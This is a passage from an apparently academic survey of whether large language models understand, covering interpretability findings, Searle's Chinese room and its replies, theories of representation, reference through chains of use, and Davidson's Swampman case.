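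Yang and colleagues then looked for the mechanism among the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found that heads in the early layers compare the words within each example and mark the third word as, say, "same as the first", largely leaving out which word it is. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict which kind of item should come next. Heads in later layers then find the word that fills the role, here "lamp". This resembles how an ordinary program handles a variable, first identifying the variable A and then looking up its value.

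The researchers tested this account by copying activations from an ABB puzzle ending in "fish lamp" into the ABA puzzle above. The right answer to both is "lamp". If the copied activations carried the word itself, the model would keep answering "lamp", but if they carried the role "same as the second", it should switch to "fish". Copying from heads in the early and middle layers pushed the model towards "fish", while heads in the later layers carried the word. When the researchers disabled the heads that mattered most, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least relevant heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only once almost all the heads in the model were disabled.

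This is strong evidence that the model solves these puzzles with something like variables, though the puzzles are very simple and the study covers only one model. Yang and colleagues think it partly vindicates both sides, because this kind of reasoning needs something like symbols, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, but nobody has to build them in. The model's design may have helped, since attention already compares items with one another and separates the information used to find an item from the item itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network has only implemented a symbolic system. That dispute hardly affects the question of understanding, because either way the model is doing more than retrieving stored cases.

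However, the model's variables are not perfectly abstract, because the activations for A still depend partly on which word A is. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a more serious case. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of a syllogism, but other mechanisms that respond to the syllogism's subject matter can override this circuit. If all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions, but the model is less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one about apples and edible fruits.

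Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have what philosophers call tacit knowledge of rules. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge, where the system stores a rule in a form that it retrieves and applies, and mere conformity, where behaviour happens to fit a rule. A tacitly known rule describes a structure inside the system that causes the behaviour, although the rule isn't written down anywhere. The heads in Llama3-70B seem to fit this description well, whereas Block's table merely conforms to the rules of English.

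### Adding a calculator or a proof checker

Developers can also give a language model explicit symbols by connecting it to an ordinary program. Suppose a model sends 4,817 × 263 to a calculator, gets back 1,266,871 and copies the result into its reply. Does the model understand multiplication better because it has the calculator?

The model's weights have not changed, so the model on its own understands no more than before. The model and calculator together can now multiply reliably by explicit rules. Budding counts rules in a system's database as that system's explicit knowledge, so the calculator's rules seem to count too if we treat the pair as one system. But a pocket calculator also has these rules, and few people would say it understands multiplication. It can't recognise that a question about the cost of 263 chairs calls for multiplying, or what the answer means for someone's budget.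 If the pair understands multiplication, it is because the model supplies these abilities and the two parts work together. One way to check is to make the calculator return a wrong answer, such as 1,267. Someone who understood multiplication would see that this was far too small, and a model that copied it without comment would be relying on the calculator blindly.

A proof checker, which tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, raises the same issue. A model that submitted random proofs until one passed would end up with a correct one, but neither the model alone nor the model and checker together would understand why the theorem was true. It would be different if the model used the checker's error messages to find the faulty step and repair the idea behind it. Developers can also train a model on the checker's verdicts, which changes its weights. The model may then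 produce better proofs even without the checker, in which case the improvement is in the model itself.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and ask what structures inside a model could make such connections. They don't require these structures to be explicit symbols. They distinguish three tiers of understanding.

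The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a single feature connects the many ways a thing can appear. In one model, researchers found a feature for eyes that responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the smiley ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes. A model needs features like this because it has to predict what comes next whichever way the thing appears.

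At the next tier, which they call state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects features in ways that reflect facts about the world. It might store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris as weights that activate a feature for Paris whenever the feature for the tower is active. Budding recounts an experiment in which researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the tower in Berlin. The model then generated text in which someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Other answers also fitted the new location, so the edit had changed more than one memorised sentence. Some models also track facts that change. Othello-GPT, a small model trained on records of Othello games, tracks the pieces on the board.

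The highest level is principled understanding, where a circuit carries out a general rule from which many facts follow. The main example is a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and could then do sums missing from its training data. A circuit that carried out EQUATION, the formula for falling objects, would also belong here.

A general procedure alone is not enough for principled understanding. Many models have a circuit called an induction head, which completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text and "Michael" appears again later, the circuit makes "Jordan" more likely to follow. It works equally well on nonsense words, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding, since it doesn't connect any facts.

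A model can use mechanisms from different tiers on the same question. When Claude 3.5 is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it uses at least two routes at once. The words "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, including football, while the name makes basketball more likely and the other sports less likely. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of which amount to understanding while others are shortcuts or memorised text. On their account, it makes little sense to place a whole model on one tier, and one has to find out which mechanisms produce its answers on a particular task.

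### When does an inner state represent something?

All three tiers assume that a model's inner states are about things such as bridges and cities. That assumption needs an argument, because matching patterns are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses the example of a frog to show that a match isn't enough. The distances between points in the space of the frog's brain activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids, because they make no difference to how well the frog gets on.

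Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent something, without claiming that every representation must meet them. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable the system to behave robustly towards the thing, meaning that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. The state must also be part of the mechanism that causes the behaviour. A street map of Toronto represents the streets for someone who uses it to find her way, but not for someone who only uses it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink to a walker whose behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

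Information here has an exact meaning. If R is the inner state and z is what it may represent, the information that R carries about z is

I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) measures how uncertain z is, and H(z | R) how uncertain it remains once we know R. Suppose that half of all prompts mention a certain bridge. Before looking inside the model, we are uncertain by one bit, as with a coin toss. If a feature is active in exactly those prompts, knowing its state removes all the uncertainty and the feature carries one bit about the bridge. If it is active at random, it carries none.

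For map-like representations, Williams also requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relations inside the map, and that its success depend on how well those relations match the relations outside. In an experiment on capital cities, researchers took the vector that a model added when it moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to output "China" could lead it to output "Beijing" instead. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but it suggests that relations between points in the model's activations affect its answers. It doesn't show that the model succeeds because those relations match real countries and capitals, since they might match only the way people write about them.

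To settle that, we would also need to know what counts as success for the model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be correctly predicting what people usually write, even though it was wrong about Poland. Williams uses the model's training to decide which kind of success matters. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, whereas later training on human judgements can reward it for getting the facts right. On this account, what a state represents depends partly on how the model was trained, an idea that the history view takes much further.

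Yetman rejects the link between representation and success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but she is still using a map. This is a good objection to the claim that every use of a representation must succeed. But it doesn't explain why the map represents Toronto and not another city whose streets happen to match it when it is upside down, which is the kind of fact that success is supposed to explain.

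### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet shows how these conditions apply to a real model. Researchers at Anthropic found it in 2024, along with millions of others, by training a second network to separate the model's overlapping features. The feature was sensitive to the bridge, because it responded to it across languages and in pictures, but a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would respond too. Beckmann and Queloz report that the researchers therefore checked that the feature was specific, and found that it reached its highest levels only when the bridge was present. Other bridges and San Francisco sights activated it weakly at most.

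The researchers also changed Claude's answers by amplifying features. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally says that it is an AI and has none. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its own towers and cables. Amplifying a feature for brain sciences changed Claude's choice of the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience.

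Yetman thinks features like these appear to meet all four conditions, and the case for the first and last is strong. The feature carries information about the bridge, and changing it changes what the model says about the bridge. The evidence that it helps the model succeed is weaker. Raising the feature to ten times its normal maximum put the model far outside its usual working range and made its answers worse. A better test would be to suppress the feature while the model answers ordinary questions about the bridge. If the model then made mistakes about the bridge but not about the Eiffel Tower, we would have good reason to think it normally relies on the feature to answer such questions correctly. Researchers also disagree about how reliably the method finds features that the model uses, since it sometimes picks up statistical accidents.

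### Are the standards made to fit us?

People may choose these standards by looking at themselves. Fodor and Pylyshyn began with what human speakers can do. Beckmann and Queloz name their tiers after concepts, facts and principles, the terms we use to describe our own thinking, and they treat a preference for few and simple principles as a mark of mature understanding. Researchers notice the features they can name and may overlook others that matter just as much to how the model works. Standards like these might exclude an intelligent being with a quite different organisation only because it wasn't like us, which Block called chauvinism.

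The suspicion is fair where a standard only describes how people think. If we required perfectly abstract symbols, people might fail too, since they also judge arguments partly by their subject matter. But Yetman and Williams do not mention people in their conditions, and scientists already apply similar ones to other animals. A rat's brain contains place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together, and in several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal. We can say that the pattern represents the rat's surroundings without supposing that rats think as we do. Beckmann and Queloz likewise want ideas of understanding that don't depend on the peculiarities of human understanding, and they accept that a model's understanding may be very strange.

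This reply justifies the standards by what the inner structure does for the system, such as letting it handle new situations. Someone who holds the ability view will then ask why understanding isn't just handling new situations, with the structure being merely how some systems do it. The best answer is still Block's table, which would handle anything a person could type in an hour but has no state that stands for John wherever he comes up. It has only a separate entry for every conversation that mentions him.

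## Searle's view that running a program is never enough

Block objected to one way of producing sensible replies, so his argument leaves open whether a better program would understand. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the program is.

### The Chinese room

Searle began with a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script" containing general information about restaurants. Searle wanted to refute the claim that such a program literally understands the story. He called the view behind this claim strong AI, which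 holds that running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

To test strong AI, Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and might not even be able to tell the writing from Japanese. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that the three batches are a script, a story and questions about the story, or that the symbols he passes back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well because he understands them. He answers the Chinese questions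 only by following the rules, without knowing what the story is about.

Searle concludes that he understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program understands none either, because it has nothing that he lacks. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since his French is better than his German, but he says the computer's understanding of the story "is zero".

### Every program, however well organised

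Searle could follow a better rulebook, one that used variables, general principles or a map of its subject, and still learn no Chinese. If he is right, any version of the inner-organisation view that describes the organisation as a program is false. He names Newell and Simon among his opponents. He does think a system's inner workings matter, but as physical processes rather than as a series of steps that any suitable device could carry out.

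In 1984 Searle put the argument as three premises and a conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form by itself neither amounts to content nor is enough to produce it.
4. So programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

"Formal" means that a program's rules identify symbols by their shape, regardless of what they mean. A logician can likewise set rules for rearranging *p* and *q* before deciding what either letter means. A belief, by contrast, has content. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and is false if there is no rain. The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise, since Searle follows the program's rules for Chinese symbols without understanding what the symbols mean.

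David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument with one about baking. In the parody, recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and form is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe can never produce a cake. The mistake is to confuse a recipe with carrying it out. Running a program is also a physical process with effects, unlike a program that is only stored. Searle can answer that the same program could run on very different materials, so any effects specific to one material don't come from the program. But then his three premises don't establish his conclusion about running programs, and he needs the Chinese room thought experiment to support it.

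In the 1990s Searle added that a physical system runs a program only if someone interprets it as doing so. He argued that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them would match the word processor WordStar. Critics replied that a computer running WordStar would have done something different if the user had pressed a different key, and nothing similar is true of the wall.

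### Is Searle only a part of what understands?

The most common objection to the Chinese room argument, known as the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a larger system. That system also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the paper he works on, and the understanding might belong to the whole. Searle replied that he could memorise everything, do the work in his head, and converse in Chinese outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, yet he still wouldn't know which Chinese word meant "hamburger".

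This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, then nothing inside him does. Jack Copeland denies that this follows, because parts of our brains may solve tensor equations whenever we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one on paper.

David Cole developed the objection further. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese how tall you are, what you had for breakfast and what you think of Mao. The program produces answers that do not describe Searle. A single program might even answer in both Chinese and Korean as if it were two people with different memories, each denying any knowledge of the other's language. Cole argues that if anyone understands the Chinese, it is a separate mind that the running program creates, so asking Searle whether he understands is asking the wrong person. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

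Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question. He argued that the only reason to think the system understands is that it has a program and gives the right answers, and he disputes that this is enough. He added that his stomach would have to count as understanding too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. The stomach is a poor comparison, because strong AI requires the right program and nobody thinks that digestion runs it. His first complaint is fair against anyone who uses the systems reply to prove that the room understands.

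Most critics need only show that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from his thought experiment. He set out to show that the program could run without producing any understanding, but his own ignorance of Chinese shows only that it could run without him understanding the language. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) therefore treats the Chinese room as a challenge to explain how a whole system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not.

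### Giving the program a body

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, cooked or eaten one. According to the robot reply, a computer might know too if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and only has more symbols to match.

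Jerry Fodor answered that a man shuffling symbols in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, but other kinds might still work. Searle is also relying again on his own ignorance of what the symbols mean. If a giant robot smashed Tokyo while he sat inside it following the rules, we would not hold him responsible, because he would not be the one acting. Likewise, it is hard to see why his ignorance should settle what the robot understands.

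But someone who thinks that the robot understands, and that a computer running the same program in a closed room does not, concedes Searle's point that the program is not enough. People who hold the history view and those who think that symbols need grounding in the world also agree with him about this. They disagree with him about what else a system needs.

### Simulating a brain

Suppose instead that the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she understands a story. If we say that this computer doesn't understand, we seem to be saying the same about her. Searle answers this brain simulator reply by imagining a man operating a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in her brain. The man follows rules for which valves to turn, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes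 understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of firings but lack the brain's power to produce understanding.

This time the man's ignorance proves very little, because nobody would expect him to learn Chinese by turning taps. Searle has to rely on our feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. We might feel the same about brain cells if we didn't already know what brains can do. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out that no single neuron understands English either.

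In a more troubling case, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the old cells did. You keep talking as before, but if Searle is right, you eventually stop meaning anything by it. This raises the questions of when that would happen and whether you would notice. Small steps can add up to a large change, as they did when McDermott turned a model of Aunt Bertha's mind into a table. However, his steps replaced the processing with stored results, while the chips preserve the pattern of processing throughout.

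Searle also says that a simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand. That follows only if understanding is like rain in this respect, and not everything is. An artificial heart, for example, pumps blood. Chalmers suggests that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how the parts are organised. Searle and his opponents disagree about whether understanding depends only on organisation, so the rainstorm comparison can't resolve their dispute.

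### How do we know about anyone else?

The other minds reply is Turing's point that we should judge a machine by its behaviour, as we judge other people. Searle answers briefly that his question is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He is right that the reply leaves out this distinction between what constitutes understanding and what is evidence for it.

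Searle still has to say what would count as evidence of a mind. He accepts that if a robot behaved like a person across a wide range of situations, we would naturally suppose that it had one. He thinks we would stop supposing this once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything the robot did. But learning this gives no reason to change their mind to someone who rejects his argument about programs, so the other minds reply returns to the dispute over whether running a program can be enough for understanding.

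The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty about evolution. Natural selection favours animals for what they do, so it could not have favoured understanding if a creature without it could do all the same things. The difficulty is less damaging than it looks. Selection favoured animals that could pump blood, and it produced hearts made of muscle, although a different pump might have worked as well. Understanding could similarly be how brains happen to produce intelligent behaviour.

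### What brains are supposed to have

Searle believed that machines can understand, because he thought that brains are machines. He also thought that an artificial brain with sufficiently similar nerve cells would think. In his view, later called biological naturalism, understanding is a biological phenomenon like digestion or photosynthesis, and physical processes in our brains cause it. Martians with a quite different chemistry might also understand, so long as that chemistry had "causal powers equal to those of the brain".

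Searle did not say what these powers are. "Equal" here means only that the powers can produce understanding, so the requirement is true but gives an engineer nothing to look for. With photosynthesis, we can check whether a process makes sugar. He says that stones, toilet paper and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff, but offers no similar check for silicon. Steven Pinker suspects that the powers lie in the pattern of connections between neurons, a pattern that a program could copy.

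Searle argues that nothing understands solely because it runs a program. A computer might still understand because of some other physical property, though he gives no reason to expect that.

### Does understanding require experience?

By 2010 Searle was saying that the Chinese room shows a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". In philosophy, intentionality means being about something. The original argument concerned understanding and does not directly support a conclusion about consciousness. Searle connects the two because he seems to hold that a mental state can be about something in its own right only if it is at least potentially conscious. The state need not be conscious at the time, since a woman who understands English still understands it during dreamless sleep.

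The wider claim that understanding requires experience has some appeal. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but understands this better after picturing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. They add that truly understanding a grieving person may require some experience of what grief is like. They also suggest that experience affects how we react to the Chinese room. A Chinese speaker presumably experiences the conversation quite differently from Searle, which may be part of why we say that only the speaker understands.

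Yet the feeling of understanding is unreliable, as when Wittgenstein's pupil exclaimed that he understood before he did. Where experience does help, it may only be a way of acquiring something else, such as a mental model. Perhaps nobody can form a good mental model of love without having been in love, but Chen and colleagues point out that the understanding could still consist in the model rather than the experience that led to it.

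The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stranger example. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you correctly answer 12, but as you heard the question, you had the conscious experience of understanding "10 and 14". If this always happened and never affected your arithmetic, it would be odd to say that you didn't understand the questions. The claim that understanding requires experience is most convincing when what is understood is itself an experience, such as grief, and much less convincing for addition or the tides.

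### A rulebook that nobody wrote

Schank's group wrote their program by hand, whereas a language model's weights encode rules that nobody wrote and that researchers can only partly decipher. Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that we find the Chinese room persuasive because we picture an old-fashioned rulebook, in which the symbols for "mountain" and "river" are related only in the ways somebody wrote down. In a trained network, the distances between the symbols' vectors reflect how the things they stand for are related. Networks trained separately on pictures and on text also develop partly matching patterns of which things are similar, which Kim takes as indirect evidence that the structure comes from the world. A reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues found that much of the apparent overall match was an effect of network size, but the match in which things are near neighbours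 held up.

Kim also argues that Searle cannot tell whether he is handling a question about emotions or one about geography, while some models have a little access to what is going on inside them. In one experiment, Jack Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it. The most capable model did so about 20% of the time under the best conditions, well above the rate for random directions. But Song and colleagues tested 21 open models and found no sign that the models' answers to questions about language revealed special knowledge of their own probabilities.

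Kim's findings do not refute Searle, and Kim does not claim they do. Searle's argument does not depend on who wrote the rules, so it still applies if he works through a trained network's calculations by hand. The room would then contain all the network's structure, including whatever lets the network report on its own activations, and he would still know no Chinese. Kim rates the room near zero for structure, but that rating is right only if the room contains the old kind of rulebook.

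The first premise still looks true of language models. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) treats a model with fixed weights as a purely formal system for rewriting text. The learned structure gives more reason to doubt the third premise. Georges Rey argues that a computation's symbols may have meanings even though one can specify the computation without mentioning them. If Yetman's conditions for representation are right, a model's activations can be about a bridge even though every step that produces them is arithmetic. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* goes further and argues that Searle's phrase "only a syntax but no semantics" was arguably true of AI in 1980 but is false of today's language models. Searle would answer that vectors are just more numbers for him to multiply. Pointing to the vectors doesn't refute him without an account of meaning like Yetman's.

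*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) looks for the knowledge in the rulebook. Someone outside the room could ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers. No finite book can list every sum, so the book must contain a method that works for numbers its author never considered. This is a good reason to think the room isn't using a table like Block's. But an adding machine also contains such a method, and Searle says adding machines understand nothing.

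### More than 6,000 years for one token

Many critics think that we judge the room wrongly because we imagine far too small a program. A rough calculation shows how far out we are. Take a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token it produces. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so one token requires

2 × 10¹¹ operations

There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. If Searle did one operation every second, without stopping to sleep, a single token would take him

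(2 × 10¹¹) ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 6,300 years

Searle would need more than 120,000 years to produce a reply of twenty tokens. With a thousand weights on each page, his rulebook would have 100 million pages, so he could not memorise it.

Most of us picture Searle's Chinese room as a man who consults a book, copies out a few symbols and passes them under the door. Searle encourages this when he scoffs at the idea that a person together with "bits of paper" might understand Chinese. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, two of his critics said the phrase showed that he misunderstood the systems reply. The Churchlands compared the Chinese room to a dark room in which someone waves a magnet, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for us to see. Pinker thinks Searle has slowed down the computation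 in the same way, until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

The calculation gives us good reason to distrust our sense that the whole room obviously doesn't understand. But after 6,300 years of arithmetic, Searle himself would still have only the number of one token and no idea what it meant. The amount of work also doesn't show that anything else in the room understands, because a network with 100 billion random weights would take him just as long to run and would produce gibberish.

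Daniel Dennett drew a stronger conclusion from the room's slowness. He held that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly can't cope with a changing world. That may be true of intelligence in practice, but it seems wrong about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett's answer is also a problem for strong AI, because the room and a fast computer run the same program. If only the computer counts as intelligent, running the program is not enough for intelligence.

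### Recent defences of the room

Some recent writers who side with Searle about language models claim less than he did. In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) uses a thought experiment to argue that language models cannot connect words to definite abstract concepts, and so cannot understand their own conversations. But Nissani assumes current designs and training methods, so the argument leaves open whether a different program could understand.

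Jovanović (2026), in *From Chinese Room to Language Models*, thinks the contrast between form and content is too narrow. On this account, the room lacks correction by reality. If the rulebook contained a mistake about hamburgers, Searle would never find out, and it would make no difference to him. Jovanović argues that a system understands only if reality can correct it in ways that matter, and that the statistical correction a language model receives is not the same thing. This is a plausible account of what many models are missing, but it doesn't show that programs can never be enough. A robot that learned from its mistakes and had something to lose by them might meet the requirement, though Searle would object that he could be inside that robot and still understand nothing.

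## The view that history decides: Swampman and selected functions

People who hold the history view agree with Searle that running a program is not enough, but they think what is missing lies in the system's past. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam held that words refer to things through a history of earlier uses, while Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander held that inner states are about things because of what selection or learning kept them for. All five were explaining meaning, and getting from meaning to understanding takes a further argument.

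### Names and chains of use

As Wheeler explains in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025), Searle thought the meaning of a name is roughly a cluster of descriptions. On this view, "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits descriptions such as "the teacher of Alexander" and "the author of the *Nicomachean Ethics*". Kripke objected that people can refer to Einstein even if the only thing they think they know about him is that he invented the atomic bomb, which he did not. In Kripke's picture, somebody first gives a thing its name, and other people then pick up the name from one another, each intending to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. They don't need to know how the name reached them, or anything true about the person it refers to.

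Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) illustrate this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with a logic student called Luke. All Luke has ever read about the mathematician Peano is one sentence, that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved it. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, although his one belief about Peano fits only Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

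Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of thing. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech, but one who calls an elm a beech is still mistaken, because she uses the word for whatever experts call a beech. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, a woman on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

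### Can a language model join the chain?

Sceptics about language models often argue that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that the shape of a string does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories. The sentence Luke read has the same history if it appears in a model's training data. If the model later produces the sentence "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", it may have picked up the name as Luke did, or it may only have reproduced the name's shape, as the ants did.

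They don't claim a decisive answer. The main difficulty is that Luke intends, at least implicitly, to use the name as other people do, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. They warn against demanding more of a model than of a young child, who can refer to things without any idea of a speech community. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with a screen of text as his only contact with the world. If Izzy learned to hold conversations on the screen, most of us would accept that he could refer to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks isolation rules out reference, but it doesn't show that a model can refer, because Izzy has a human brain and presumably has intentions.

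Koch argued in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) that a model's words can refer even if the model has no intentions. Koch's later paper, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, explains why. People can start using an old name for something new, as when someone calls a dog Napoleon, so we need an intention to keep a name attached to its bearer. Developers build a model to use words as its training texts use them, and the model can't decide to do otherwise, so its design keeps names attached to their bearers without an intention.

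Mitchell Green called this strategy needlessly controversial in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. He objected that models don't use words as we do, because they learn from statistics about where words occur and can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch answers that people and models can continue the same practice by different means, and that on Kripke's account speakers need not be able to recognise what they name. That seems right, since Luke could not have recognised Peano either.

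Wheeler has a more serious objection, which is that training doesn't treat the texts as sentences about anyone. Wheeler compares it to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it makes no difference what Kant meant by his sentences. Wheeler thinks a model's answers can still be true or false, because its designers meant it to give true ones, just as a thermostat's makers meant it to display the right temperature. The comparison with counting is not quite fair, because how often "and" occurs has very little to do with a book's subject, whereas the words that tend to follow "Peano" depend a great deal on what Peano did. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which is weak evidence.

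Even if Koch is right, referring to something falls far short of understanding it. Luke, for example, refers to Peano without understanding anything about him.

### How a state can be wrong

Chains of use also leave unexplained how thoughts come to be about things, since the people who first named Peano could already think about him. A theory of meaning has to explain this. The simplest suggestion, that an inner state is about whatever causes it, fails because it would make error impossible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On this suggestion, her state is about cats or small foxes, so she has made no mistake. Anything else that fooled her would also become part of what the state was about.

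Millikan, Dretske and Neander solve this problem by appealing to functions. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because past hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive and reproduce, and that is why there are hearts today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but animals don't have hearts because of the noise. A heart that stops pumping still has its function, so we can say it is failing. Suppose Joan's brain has kept a certain state because it helped her deal with cats. The state then has a selected function that involves cats, and it is wrong when a fox sets it off. Learning can give a state a function within a single lifetime, so the theory could also apply to a trained network, even though it has no ancestors.

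Knowing the history still leaves room for disagreement about what a state represents. Dretske discussed bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them point them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean leads down to safe mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have misled them if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

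Millikan and Neander disagree in the same way about a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. Millikan asks what had to be there for snapping to feed the frog's ancestors, and concludes that the frog's inner state represents food. Neander asks what the frog's eyes and brain can respond to. They can't detect whether something is nutritious, so she concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, it has made a mistake according to Millikan but not according to Neander. They could disagree about this even if they agreed about every event in frog evolution. Two people who know exactly how a language model was trained could also disagree about whether its states represent the world or only what people write.

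### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that poses a problem for the view that history determines meaning, which he held himself. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, creates an exact physical copy of Davidson. This copy, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and talks to his family and friends, who notice nothing wrong. But no selection or learning has shaped Swampman's brain, so on the theories above its states have no functions and are not about anything. The theories therefore imply that Swampman has no beliefs or desires, and that when he says it is raining, he says nothing true or false.

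Most people find this very hard to believe, but some defenders of selected functions accept it. Neander argues that a habit misleads us. Anything in nature as intricate as an eye is a product of selection, so we automatically assume that Swampman's eyes have functions, and then that his brain states have meanings. She and Millikan also compare their theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, though such water was impossible. Perhaps a Swampman with thoughts is equally impossible, even though we can imagine one.

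The comparison with water shows that such intuitions can be wrong, but gives little reason to think that this one is. We accept that water is H₂O partly because its chemistry explains why it behaves as it does. Swampman's brain explains what he does as well as Davidson's brain explained what Davidson did, with no appeal to history. Defenders can answer that some things do depend on the past. A perfect copy of your daughter would not be your daughter, and biologists classify species partly by descent. The question is whether having a thought is more like being someone's daughter or pumping blood, which any suitable pump can do.

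Consciousness makes the strict view harder to accept. Many philosophers think that a person's experience at any moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman has the same experiences as Davidson, and when he looks at a tomato, it seems to him that something red is there. That experience appears to be about something. Dretske avoids this problem by denying that experience depends only on present physical state. Others say that Swampman could be conscious without any of his states being about anything.

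David Papineau suggests that the theory only has to be true of the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. That might satisfy a biologist, but it does not address whether two systems that work identically could differ in meaning because of their pasts. This question can arise in practice for artificial systems, because developers can copy them.

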